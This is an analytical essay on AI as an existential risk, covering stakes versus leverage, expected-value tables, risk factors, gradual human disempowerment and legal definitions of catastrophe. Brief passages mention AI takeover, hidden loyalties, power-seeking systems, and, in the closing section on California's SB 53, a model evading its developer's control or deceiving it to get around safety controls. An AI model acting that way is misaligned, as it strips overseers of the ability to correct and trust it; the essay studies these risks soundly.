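The stakes of a transformation are how much better or worse the future could be depending on how it goes. Leverage is how far people at the time can change the long-run outcome in a direction they can foresee. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) argued that high stakes do not imply high leverage. He agreed that the long-term future matters a great deal, that technology will probably make it very different from the present, and that AI is likely to be among the most transformative technologies, but argued that it does not follow that working on AI is a good way to improve the future.

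His examples are electricity, the steam engine, the wheel and steel. It is very hard to imagine what anyone could have done early in their development that would foreseeably have had a lasting benefit. An Englishman in 1780 who wanted industry to go well for people today would probably have had little idea how to help.

He might have done more good by joining the campaign against the slave trade, which Parliament banned in 1807. This fits AI Impacts' last counterargument, that some of the most valuable actions are not attempts to influence a development.

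AI Impacts makes a related point about step 4, that people's ability to influence a development matters as much as the stakes, so one should estimate both instead of treating difficulty as an occasional exception. Suppose one development has stakes of 1,000, and a career spent on it would change the chance of the better outcome by one in a million. The expected benefit is 0.001. If another has stakes of only 10 but a career would change the chance by one in a thousand, the expected benefit is 0.01, ten times as much.

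Garfinkel's reply works well against the 2021 version of the argument, which concludes that AI is worth influencing. It does not work against the 2024 version, because having little influence over a risk is a reason to work on something else but doesn't make the risk smaller. An asteroid heading for Earth in 1780, for example, would have been an existential risk, although no one could have deflected it.

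Ngo agrees that the case for working on AI safety requires leverage, and he guesses that AI offers more of it than industrialisation did. He expects AI to develop faster, which would mean fewer people hold power during the transition. Garfinkel accepts that people might eventually give machines so much responsibility that they could not take it back, but in 2018 he did not expect that to happen soon unless something went quite wrong.

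### Instability, lock-in and accidents

Garfinkel then considered three specific ways AI might do lasting harm, beginning with instability. Countries may compete harder for the economic and military benefits of AI, and the balance of power between them may shift. New weapons could favour attack over defence or make accidental escalation more likely. Leaders could misread their rivals when technology is changing quickly, and unemployment or inequality could weaken governments at home.

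Garfinkel found these concerns plausible, but thought researchers had not done enough work to know whether AI would be destabilising. He also doubted that a mid-sized war by historical standards would affect the very long run. He thought a nuclear war might, because it would be hard to be more than 99% sure that humanity would recover.

The danger of war has since become more prominent. In an update to *The Precipice*, Ord says that nuclear war seemed a forgotten threat when he was writing the book, and that the chance of one has risen. But this doesn't show how much AI adds to the danger, so Garfinkel's first doubt still has some force.

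The second is lock-in. Garfinkel mentions the design of the US Constitution and the outcome of the Second World War as examples of past decisions that have lasted. He objects that very few choices, apart from those behind the major religions, have shaped the world for many centuries, and that people could rarely have known in advance which choices would turn out well. It is also hard to know what to preserve for a world that will be very different. He thought truly irreversible decisions about AI were unlikely in the near future, even if progress was rapid.

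Later work has weakened his appeal to history. The AI-run institutions that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe, and the coups that Forethought describes, would not depend on people the way past regimes did. But neither work shows that anyone will soon make an irreversible decision.

Garfinkel's third case is accidents, in which AI systems behave in ways their designers did not intend. The standard scenario at the time was the sudden AI takeover, which Hanson also doubts. In this scenario, a single system leaps ahead of all others, and its owner then gives it a simple goal such as making paperclips.

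Garfinkel pointed out that the case for this scenario came mostly from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and that few sceptics had examined it in detail. He doubted that one system would make such a jump. He also thought the scenario had the order of events wrong, because developers using machine learning generally choose the feedback first, and the system becomes capable gradually during training. Such systems can also learn behaviour that nobody could specify precisely, such as recognising faces or flying a helicopter, so it was unclear to him why human preferences should be uniquely hard to learn.

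His last point has held up, since language models can now follow complicated instructions given in ordinary language. But a system that understands an instruction may still fail to obey it, and the hidden loyalties that Forethought describes would be an example.

The arguments about accidents have changed too. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) cites several later books on how to give AI systems the right values, as well as work on systems that seek power without being superintelligent. Garfinkel had already met researchers who feared accidents but whose arguments no longer relied on a single enormous jump.

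He considered such shifts a possible warning sign. If a community's interest in AI stays constant while its reasons change, its members may be looking for ways to justify what they already believe. He admitted that his own main concern had moved from accidents to instability. Still, machine learning changed a great deal over the same period, and people who had kept exactly the same arguments would have been ignoring the evidence.

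The same hazard can also lead to very different outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates recoverable disruption or catastrophe from irreversible collapse, permanent human disempowerment and extinction.

### Expected gains and the risk of extinction

A numerical example shows how a transition could be both dangerous and beneficial. Suppose extinction has a value of 0 and the future without advanced AI is worth 100. Developing AI has a 70% chance of leading to a future worth 300, a 25% chance of a future worth 50 and a 5% chance of extinction. The expected value is

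0.70 × 300 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.05 × 0 = 222.5

The transition more than doubles expected value, so it qualifies as an existential eucatastrophe in Greaves's sense. It also carries a 5% risk of extinction. With less favourable chances, entering the transition can itself be an existential catastrophe:

| Chance of a future worth 300 | Chance of a future worth 50 | Chance of extinction | Expected value | Change from 100 |
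|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25% | 5% | 222.5 | +122.5 |
| 35% | 15% | 50% | 112.5 | +12.5 |
| 20% | 30% | 50% | 75 | −25 |
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 45 | −55 |

In the last row, the transition removes 55% of what extinction would remove, so it is an existential catastrophe if the threshold, α, is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9. The possible futures are the same in every row, and only their probabilities differ. Knowing that AI will "change everything" is not enough to determine which row applies.

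The second row may be the most troubling, because expected value rises even though humanity has only an even chance of surviving. Many people would refuse that gamble, especially on behalf of others who had no say in it. They may accept the arithmetic but give extra weight to the worst outcomes, or believe that nobody has the right to impose such a risk.

The result also depends heavily on the value of the best future. Someone who thinks that future would be worth 120 instead of 300 would put the expected value in the first row at 96.5, slightly below that of a future without AI, so accepting the 5% chance of extinction would bring no expected gain.

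Even the size of the existential risk depends on the baseline. Compared with the original 100, a future worth 50 is a loss of exactly half, which does not exceed the threshold of 0.5. But once the transition in the first row is under way, the expected value of the future is 222.5. An event that then left humanity with the future worth 50 would remove about 78% of that value, making it an existential catastrophe. The chance of an existential catastrophe is therefore 5% when measured from before the transition, but could be as high as 30% when measured from just after it begins.

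On these numbers, even people who favour the transition should want to make it safer. If safety work moved four percentage points of probability from extinction to the best future, the expected value would rise from 222.5 to 234.5. That gain of 12 is the value of the safety work, and it would be worth having even though the transition was already a good bet.

### AI as an existential risk factor

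A transformation can also add to existential risk indirectly. Following Ord, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen define an existential risk factor as a situation or event that may not be an existential risk in itself, but that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or makes people less able to respond to one. If X is an existential catastrophe and F is the factor, the part about likelihood can be written as

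P(X | F) > P(X | not F)

where P(X | F) is the probability of X given F.

The usual example is a war between great powers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a war has a 20% chance of happening this century, and that the chance of an existential catastrophe is 8% with a war and 2% without one. The total risk is then 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.2%. Ruling out war would lower it to 2%, so war contributes 1.2 percentage points. According to 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, Ord puts the real contribution at more than one percentage point over the next century, more than he attributes to all natural risks combined.

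As in Greaves's test, a risk factor has to affect the danger, not merely reveal it. Ord's update gives an example from climate change. Cutting emissions reduced the risk, whereas evidence that the climate is less sensitive to emissions than feared showed that the risk had been lower all along.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that existing AI could be a risk factor even if nobody builds a machine with general human abilities. Rivalry over AI could make countries less willing to cooperate, encourage them to neglect safety and increase the chance of war. AI surveillance gives governments more power over their citizens. Large technology companies can also be hard to regulate. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine.

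Each of these pathways is plausible, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their claim as a hypothesis. They deliberately say little about AI's benefits, though they accept that AI could also help people respond to existential risks. The EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* calls anything that makes an existential catastrophe less likely an "existential security factor", and AI could also be one.

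Suppose humanity faces an 8% chance of catastrophe if it never develops advanced AI. If it does develop it, AI adds a risk of 3% but reduces the risk from everything else to 2%, for a total of about 5%. AI would then be a source of existential risk and, on balance, a security factor. If AI instead left the other risks unchanged, the total would be nearly 11%. AI Impacts' question about baselines also matters here, because nobody can tell whether AI raises or lowers the total without estimating the risk in a world without it.

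The concept of a risk factor is also very broad, because it covers anything that raises the probability of existential catastrophe at all. Calling a large social change a risk factor is therefore not very informative until someone estimates how much it raises that probability. *A critique of The Precipice* imagines one person who prioritizes AI because it poses the largest direct risk and another who prioritizes nuclear war partly because it is a risk factor. The paper expresses doubt that Ord's methods could settle their disagreement.

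Part of the difficulty is double counting. If war is dangerous mainly because it might lead someone to release an engineered disease, then estimates of the risk from war and the risk from pandemics include much of the same danger. Each estimate shows how much people might gain by preventing that one risk, but adding the two would exaggerate the total.

### Rebuilding institutions

Cowen expects AI to change society enormously, but he describes the result as a long period of reconstruction. He thinks people will have to rebuild nearly every human institution, and that this will be the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken. He compares it to the ship of Theseus, the puzzle about whether a ship stays the same ship after its owners have replaced every plank. On this view, a society could replace all its institutions without collapsing at any point.

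Cowen is less sure that people will do it well. He admires the older buildings of Buffalo, New York, but thinks people in a rich and capable country made a mess of rebuilding the city after the Second World War. He would also dread having to rewrite the US Constitution today. These would be serious losses, but later generations could repair them if they still controlled their own institutions. In the strong version of Ngo's argument, they would not. Cowen's examples don't address that version, because people made all the decisions in Buffalo.

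Cowen also describes AI's early effects on work. By July 2026, he said, a think tank was advertising for one person who would use AI agents to do as much as a whole think tank once did. He was working harder because of AI, and he thought ambitious young people would have to do the same to keep up. He expected leisure to increase eventually, but he did not expect mass unemployment. These are the observations and forecasts of one economist, in a field that AI has reached early. They suggest a change in how some people work, far smaller than the Industrial Revolution.

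He thinks much more change is coming, but not within the year or two that some people at AI companies expect. The United States took about forty years to distribute electricity optimally. He expects AI to spread faster than that, but people will still be involved, and they are slow to reorganise.

### The pace of change

If Cowen is right about human bottlenecks, they could protect society by giving people time to notice mistakes. The danger is greater if the technology advances quickly while institutions adapt at their usual speed. People need time to understand a problem, argue about it and agree on a response. When events move too fast for that, people can lose control of the outcome even if no machine or dictator tries to seize it.

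Suppose a technology creates one serious social problem every ten years, and institutions take five years to solve each one. The average number of unsolved problems at any time is one half. If a new problem arrives every three months instead, the average rises to twenty, though each problem is no worse than before. Britain took decades to get young children out of its mills and mines, and it had fewer new technologies to deal with at the time.

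Cowen describes something similar, though his main worry is exhaustion. People work out how to adapt their institutions to AI, then have to start again three months later when new models arrive. He wonders whether progress will keep accelerating, and suggests that life may need it to level off eventually. *Agreements Have a Clock* goes further and treats rapid jumps in capability as dangerous in themselves.

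AI might also help institutions keep up. If it cut the time to solve each problem from five years to three months, only one problem would be outstanding on average, even though new ones would arrive faster. AI could summarise evidence, draft laws and test policies, but elections and negotiations may be harder to speed up, since people would still need time to decide.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue for faster technological progress on the assumption that the danger depends only on the level of technology. If it also depends on how quickly technology advances, faster progress brings more risk per year for fewer years, and the total risk could rise or fall.

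For example, suppose a stage of development lasts twenty years at a risk of 0.5% a year. The chance of surviving it is about 90%. If people pass through it in five years and the yearly risk stays the same, the chance rises to about 98%. But if moving faster raises the yearly risk to 4%, the chance falls to about 82%. Faster progress is safer in this case only if the yearly risk stays below about four times its original level.

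## Gradual loss of human influence to AI

People could also lose control slowly, even if they could keep up with each change. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that ordinary competition could lead companies, governments and individuals to hand more and more work and decisions to AI, until humans had no real say in the direction of their civilisation. This could happen without an AI system scheming against people or a small group deliberately seizing power. If the argument is right, the social change itself would be the existential catastrophe, and there might be no war, coup or accident to prevent.

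### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, though far from all of it. People keep these systems useful partly through deliberate action, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so they break down if people's needs go too badly unmet. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

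In the United States, workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. A café serves coffee because its customers can pay, and most of them can pay because an employer needs their labour. This works even if the farmers, shippers and baristas who supply the coffee don't care about the customers. If AI systems did nearly every job better and more cheaply, employers would have little reason to pay wages, and most customers would need another source of income.

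Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do others. A calculator does the arithmetic, but a person still has to know which calculation is useful. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could eventually do both. In their simple model, wages rise while automation spreads, then collapse before AI can do every task. If the model is right, a long period of rising wages would not show that workers were safe.

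Culture has depended on people too, because customs and ideas needed human followers to spread. A belief that ruined its followers' communities tended to disappear with them. Hanson thinks this kind of selection has weakened even without AI. If AI systems wrote, recommended and responded to most content, a harmful idea could keep spreading without any human community to support it.

As an early example, Kulveit and colleagues describe "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became part of the training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then make models from other companies behave like Sydney. The harm was small, and the example is weak evidence that culture can do without people, since it was people who found Sydney interesting enough to share.

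Governments also rely on people's cooperation, as Forethought's report on coups points out. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded mainly by AI profits to a "rentier state", which gets most of its money from a source such as oil. Such a state depends less on its citizens' taxes, so it has less reason to listen to them. If it also used AI for its police, army and civil service, it would need its citizens for very little.

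Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards, so the comparison does not show that democracy must fail once a state has another source of income. But Norway still needs its people to work, pay taxes and run the government, so its example does not show what would happen if a state no longer needed its people for any of these.

### How losses could spread

A company that required human approval for every decision might lose business to a faster rival, and a country that kept AI out of its army might fear neighbours that did not. Expectations could speed up the loss of human influence, because students have less reason to spend years learning a skill they expect AI to master. Employers would then find fewer skilled people and turn to AI sooner.

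Governments now regulate markets, and a healthy system might similarly correct a failing one. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between systems can also do harm. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits for decades to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Companies that profited from replacing people with AI could use their profits in the same way, and the resulting policies would make them richer still.

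Some remedies would also shift the problem from one part of society to another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen a generous income. This prevents poverty, but it makes citizens dependent on a state that no longer needs them. If the government also controls AI-generated propaganda, it gains more power over what voters hear. Giving voters more direct control over the government would protect them from officials, but if AI had already distorted their opinions, the distortion would do more damage.

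This part of the argument shows that a loss of human influence in one system can spread to others, but not that it will. For example, a well-informed electorate could use its political power to protect people's economic power. For losses to keep spreading, the pressure to delegate to AI has to be stronger than people's efforts to limit delegation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it is, but they support this with examples of incentives rather than measurements.

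### When the result becomes existential

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than ever but direct a shrinking share of the world's resources. They may still vote, though politicians rely on AI to write laws and interpret existing ones. Human art might flourish while most culture develops without human influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new ways to create and share their work but remain marginal in the states around them.

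In the absolute form of this loss, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI-run businesses could outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, so food might become unaffordable even as the economy grew. This could lead to human extinction even if no one intended it.

The point at which the existential catastrophe begins is less clear. In their main argument, Kulveit and colleagues apply the term to a situation in which people can no longer "meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", and add that even survival may then become impossible. Elsewhere they say that losing influence would be an enormous loss of human potential even if people remained prosperous. That prosperous outcome is harder to classify by Greaves's test, because the answer depends on how much one values freedom, as it does for a contented society under a permanent dictatorship.

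The answer also depends on whether the AI systems that use most of the resources can have good lives. The absolute form is easier to classify because few people would have any comfort to make up for their loss of freedom.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a different gradual path, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh calls this risk "accumulative" and contrasts it with "decisive" risk, which comes from an abrupt, large-scale event such as a sudden AI takeover.

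Her main example is an imagined world in 2040 with several serious problems, none of which threatens humanity alone. Fake content has made sensible public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use insecure household devices to attack power and communication networks. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves, and trading algorithms have made markets unstable.

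Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People who no longer trust the news or their governments cannot agree on what has happened. Countries busy with their own emergencies fail to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh borrows from systems analysis, the study of how parts of a complex system affect one another. Failures spread along the connections between the economy, politics and the military, and each failure makes the next harder to contain. A simple model shows why a loss of resilience can matter more than the trigger. Suppose the worst shock in a given year has probability e^(−s) of being larger than s, and society collapses if that shock is larger than its resilience, r. If r is 10, society collapses about once in 22,000 years on average. If smaller disruptions reduce r to 5, it collapses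 about once in 150 years, and if r falls to 2, about once in seven, even though the shocks are no worse than before.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points out how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection might make a collapse global, but it does not explain why the collapse would be permanent, and most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years. Her scenario would certainly be a global catastrophe, but to class it as existential she would also need to explain why the survivors could never rebuild.

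The two accounts differ most in how institutions fail. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, they stop working, and the blackouts make this obvious to everyone. In the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues, institutions may work better than ever but gradually stop serving people, and this requires no trigger or collapse. Backup power and secure networks would help prevent the blackouts, but they would do little to preserve human influence and could even make an AI-run economy harder for people to shut down.

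### Must an existential catastrophe be an event?

Kasirzadeh quotes Ord as using "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event", rather than several events that are bad only when taken together. That seems to exclude gradual disempowerment. But Convergence Analysis notes that Ord places the catastrophe in climate change at the moment humanity passes the point of no return, even if the worst effects arrive much later. A slow process can have such a point without anyone noticing it.

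Humanity could also lose control to AI without any single decisive step, as in a gradual slide into stagnation. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective capacity to "set and reset goals", and describes how people could lose it through many local decisions to delegate, each of them often rational. Suppose a future in which people keep control is worth 100, a future in which they lose it is worth 10, and at first they are certain to keep it. Ten thousand organisations then each delegate a little more to AI, and each lowers the chance of keeping control by 0.008 percentage points. One such decision reduces the expected value by 0.0072, which is too small a loss to call a catastrophe, but all of them together reduce it from 100 to 28.

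A regulator who assessed ten thousand decisions separately might approve all of them, so it makes sense for the term to cover a long process, as Greaves's definition does. Ord's narrower usage has the practical advantage of making clear what to prevent. A warning about one dangerous machine is much easier to act on than a warning about "delegation" in general.

The people living through such a process might also disagree about whether anything was wrong. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom Convergence Analysis quotes, writes that there may be no "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails". *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people can in principle recognise that they have lost income or political power, but that culture shapes the preferences they use to judge culture. If AI changed those preferences, people might experience the change simply as wanting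 different things.

AI could make people content with their loss of influence, but relying on this argument is dangerous. If discontent shows that people have lost influence and contentment shows that AI has captured their minds, no evidence could count against the theory. The claim that people would not notice the loss is also too strong. Older people remember how things were, and foreigners and dissenters can make comparisons. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that society has slowly become more aware of online radicalisation and social media addiction. A loss can be catastrophic without looking that way, but anyone who claims that one has happened should be able to name something that people can no longer do.

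### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) is the most detailed critique of both accounts. Jedlička argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both treat society as a largely passive recipient of technology. The feedback loops they describe all make matters worse, and they give little attention to the opposite kind, in which people notice a danger and organise against it.

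Workers have often resisted technology that threatened their jobs. English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers.

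Jedlička also expects different societies to take different paths. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, while the Communist Party in China can control both the use of AI and what people say about it. Early decisions can have lasting effects, as when the British Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks in 1846. He therefore doubts that human influence would decline smoothly everywhere.

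Personal relationships with AI could divide people further. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children formed strong bonds within days with robots that could not speak. Some people might grow up to defend the AI systems they love, while others might resent machines that seem to limit their freedom. He imagines conflict between "AI-loyalists", including people whose jobs depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals".

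Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden change in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI. This change could come before the technology and prevent it from ever being developed. A warning about disempowerment might then turn out to be wrong because people believed it and acted to prevent the disempowerment.

Jedlička's criticism exposes a real gap, but the replies to it are strong. As he acknowledges, the machine-breakers had little lasting effect. Strikes would lose much of their force if AI could replace the strikers. Kulveit and colleagues add that a state with advanced AI might predict unrest and prevent it. Most of Jedlička's examples come from periods when ordinary people still had this leverage, so they show that resistance is likely but not that it would succeed late in the process.

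Differences between countries may not offer much protection, because competition could favour countries that don't restrict AI, much as it favoured societies that farmed. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries restrict AI and others do not, the most powerful economies could be the ones whose people have the least influence.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kulveit and colleagues do not think the outcome is inevitable, and they propose limits on what AI may own or decide, taxes on its profits, and faster and more representative forms of democracy. But they expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Jedlička accepts that some futures may end in disempowerment, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, but he gives no probabilities. Conflict over AI could also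 be dangerous in itself. The main disagreement is whether people would resist while withholding their labour, taxes or obedience would still have an effect.

### Owners, voters and the comfortably idle

Another objection is that somebody would own the AI systems, and owners have strong reasons to keep control of them. The danger would then be inequality among humans, as power moved from workers to shareholders. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's reply that ownership is not enough to keep power when an economy changes quickly. For example, the English landed aristocracy began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

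However, the aristocrats lost power to other people, and many of them stayed rich. Owners would lose power to machines only if they let AI systems manage wealth and could not overrule them. They might do this because human supervision made their businesses too slow to compete. Suppose people direct 99% of the world's wealth and unsupervised AI systems direct 1%. If the wealth directed by people grows by 5% a year and the wealth directed by AI grows by 15%, the two amounts are about equal after fifty years. After a hundred years, people direct only about 1% of the total, although the wealth they direct has grown more than 130-fold.

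The growth rates are invented, and a law against unsupervised AI wealth would change the result. But the example shows that people could become steadily richer and still lose nearly all their economic influence, without the owners having an obvious reason to object in any single year.

Some would say that this hardly matters, because retired people do little paid work yet in many countries live comfortably and have considerable political influence. Humanity as a whole might enjoy a similar retirement. The difficulty, as with Hanson's comparison, is that today's pensioners depend on other humans. If every human retired, their income would depend on institutions in which no human did essential work. They might be treated well for centuries, but they would have little way to defend themselves if that changed.

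Voters could try to secure their position while governments still needed them, for example by adding a right to a share of AI profits to the constitution. A constitutional right would protect them better than a company's promise, but it works only if someone enforces it. If AI systems interpreted and enforced the law, the protection would depend on whether people could still correct those systems.

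### Attempts to model the pathway

Several recent works try to specify more exactly which steps would have to occur for humans to lose influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps one route, in which AI systems with general abilities come into wide use and displace human workers, who then cannot afford what they need to survive and lose their autonomy. Chin thinks that because people want capable AI for good reasons, most precautions would have to come later in the chain, in how society adopts AI and provides for people.

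Chin compares the danger to the "Flash Crash" of May 2010. A large sell order set off a rush of selling by trading algorithms, which erased almost $1 trillion from the value of US shares. Algorithms had taken years to become so important in the market, but the crash lasted only minutes. The comparison suits Kasirzadeh's account better than the route Chin maps, which comes from Kulveit and colleagues. The crash is also an example of a system recovering, since prices rebounded within half an hour.

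*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) focuses on individual choices. It argues that as AI becomes smarter, people who make their own decisions will get worse results than people who follow AI advice, so deciding for oneself will come to seem irrational. People will then lose skills such as critical thinking through lack of practice. The paper compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints someone to manage another person's affairs. A court can end a conservatorship when the person recovers, but people who had lost those skills would find it hard to show that they were ready to make their own decisions again.

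Taking advice from AI does not always reduce a person's influence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, distinguishes deferring to AI from being disempowered by it. Relying on AI is disempowering if, for example, it gives people a distorted view of reality or leads them to value judgements that are not really their own. The study also suggests how individual cases could affect society. Teams of people and AI assistants might outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflected human values less well. Important work could then drift away from what people want while humans still took part in it.

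*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives the clearest conditions for calling a loss of human influence permanent disempowerment. People must have lost the practical ability to shape important goals, challenge decisions and change the rules that govern AI. They must also have no realistic way of ever regaining that ability. Widespread automation by itself meets neither condition.

One can combine these conditions in a simple calculation. Let D be very extensive delegation to AI, L the loss of human influence and N the permanent absence of any way to restore it. The chance that all three occur is

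P(D) × P(L | D) × P(N | D and L)

Multiplying invented probabilities of 80%, 30% and 25% gives 6%. Halving any one of them halves the result, so people could make the outcome much less likely while keeping the benefits of delegation, either by protecting their influence or by making sure they could regain it.

Nobody has good evidence for the real probabilities, and Chin does not try to estimate them. Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to human extinction. That is one person's judgement, and it concerns a worse outcome than a comfortable loss of influence.

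### Signs of permanent disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also measure how many major business decisions AI systems make, how much money those systems spend without supervision and how much popular culture they produce. In politics, they would watch how complicated laws become and whether elections still affect what governments do.

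Most of these figures would measure how much people had delegated, not whether they could take it back. For example, a fall in labour's share of income need not be permanent. On Allen's account, the share fell in industrialising Britain and later recovered. A fall would be more worrying if employers no longer needed workers, because nothing in the economy would then push wages back up.

A better test looks at what happens when people try to change something:

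| Sign | Ordinary economic change | Voluntary delegation | Permanent disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour's share of income | May fall and recover | May fall and stay low | Probably stays near zero |
| Attempts to overrule AI decisions | Often succeed | Usually succeed, though people seldom try | Fail even with wide public support |
| Return to human control | Possible at some cost | Possible, because people keep the necessary skills and powers | No realistic way to do it |
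| Evidence of how well AI serves people | People can gather it themselves | People can check what AI tells them | Comes only from AI systems that nobody can check |

A society can delegate a task to AI without losing influence over it. Suppose two cities let AI run their water supply to the same degree. The first city still has influence over its supply, since its council changed the system's priorities last year and its engineers practise running it by hand. The second city has lost that influence. Its council has voted three times to change the priorities, but nothing has happened, because nobody understands the system and the city would run out of water within a day if anyone switched it off.

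Even there, the loss may not be permanent. The council could train engineers or build a simpler system if it had the money and the legal power. It would be a much worse sign if the council tried and failed because AI systems also controlled the budget, the courts and the only companies able to do the work. One such failure would prove little, but repeated failures across many cities and countries would be strong evidence that the loss was permanent.

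The success rate can mislead if people stop attempting changes. Suppose governments attempt twenty major changes to AI-run services in one decade and eighteen succeed, then attempt only two in the next and both succeed. The rate rises from 90% to 100%, but officials may have given up on every change they expected to fail, or they may be satisfied with the services as they are. Regular drills would help distinguish the two explanations, because people would test their ability to take over whether or not they wanted to at the time.

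The military has particular reason to watch for gradual change. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that small losses of control may go unnoticed until humans have given up their authority, and proposes following the same systems over time. An army could record how often officers reject an AI recommendation, how long they have to consider it and whether their objections prove correct. A 99% approval rate might just reflect a very good system if officers reviewed each recommendation carefully, but it would mean almost nothing if they had two seconds to decide.

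No observation can prove that people will never regain their influence, and by the time every sign in the last column had appeared, it would probably be too late to act. Governments would therefore need to set limits in advance. For example, they could require a hospital to show once a year that its staff can care for patients for a week without AI, and forbid it to give AI any more work until it passes.

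## Where laws and forecasting surveys draw the line

Laws that limit AI and forecasting surveys need a more precise threshold for catastrophe than Bostrom, Ćirković and Ord gave, because a court must be able to apply the law and everyone must read the survey questions in the same way. Since 2022, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have written several definitions, and an event that counts as a catastrophe under one may not count under another.

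### Extinction and setbacks in US federal law

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022. Its definitions, now in *Title 6* of the U.S. Code, describe existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", so a permanent world dictatorship would not qualify. Global catastrophic risk covers "events or incidents" serious enough to significantly harm or set back human civilisation worldwide.

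The Act sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. Most of its examples are sudden, such as nuclear war and asteroid impacts, and it lists changes to the climate only if they are "sudden and severe". It also lists threats from emerging technologies, which could include AI. Mass unemployment or a slow decline of democracy might qualify if it set civilisation back everywhere, but an official would first have to treat the change as an event.

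Another term, "global catastrophic and existential threats", includes threats that could destroy critical infrastructure. Federal law defines critical infrastructure by its importance to the United States, so a disaster confined to that country could apparently count as global. An earlier version of the bill, summarised in ProPublica's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), also mentioned events that would "destroy" civilisation. The final definition omits "destroy", but destroying civilisation would surely count as harming it.

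The Act's loose drafting does little harm because its duties fall on officials and no one is fined for putting a risk in the wrong category. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency must coordinate an assessment of these risks. They had a year to send Congress the first report and must send another every ten years.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

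California's SB 53 does impose duties on companies. It has been in force since January 2026 and applies to developers of "frontier models", which are AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to one of two harms:

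- the death or serious injury of more than 50 people
- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property.

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evades the control of its developer or user. The law excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

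Bostrom and Ćirković said an earthquake that killed 10,000 people would be too small to count as a global catastrophe. California's threshold is far lower, at about 50 deaths. A low threshold makes sense for a law meant to prevent disasters, because a model that could help someone poison 51 people might also help them poison thousands.

An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 people, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, but it also covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct". If an AI system used the same trick to steal $2 million from each of 600 companies over a year, the $1.2 billion total would probably have met the draft definition as one scheme. Under the final wording, a court would have to decide whether the thefts were one incident or 600.

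The law also covers some warning signs below the threshold. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. These incidents include a loss of control that injures one person. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

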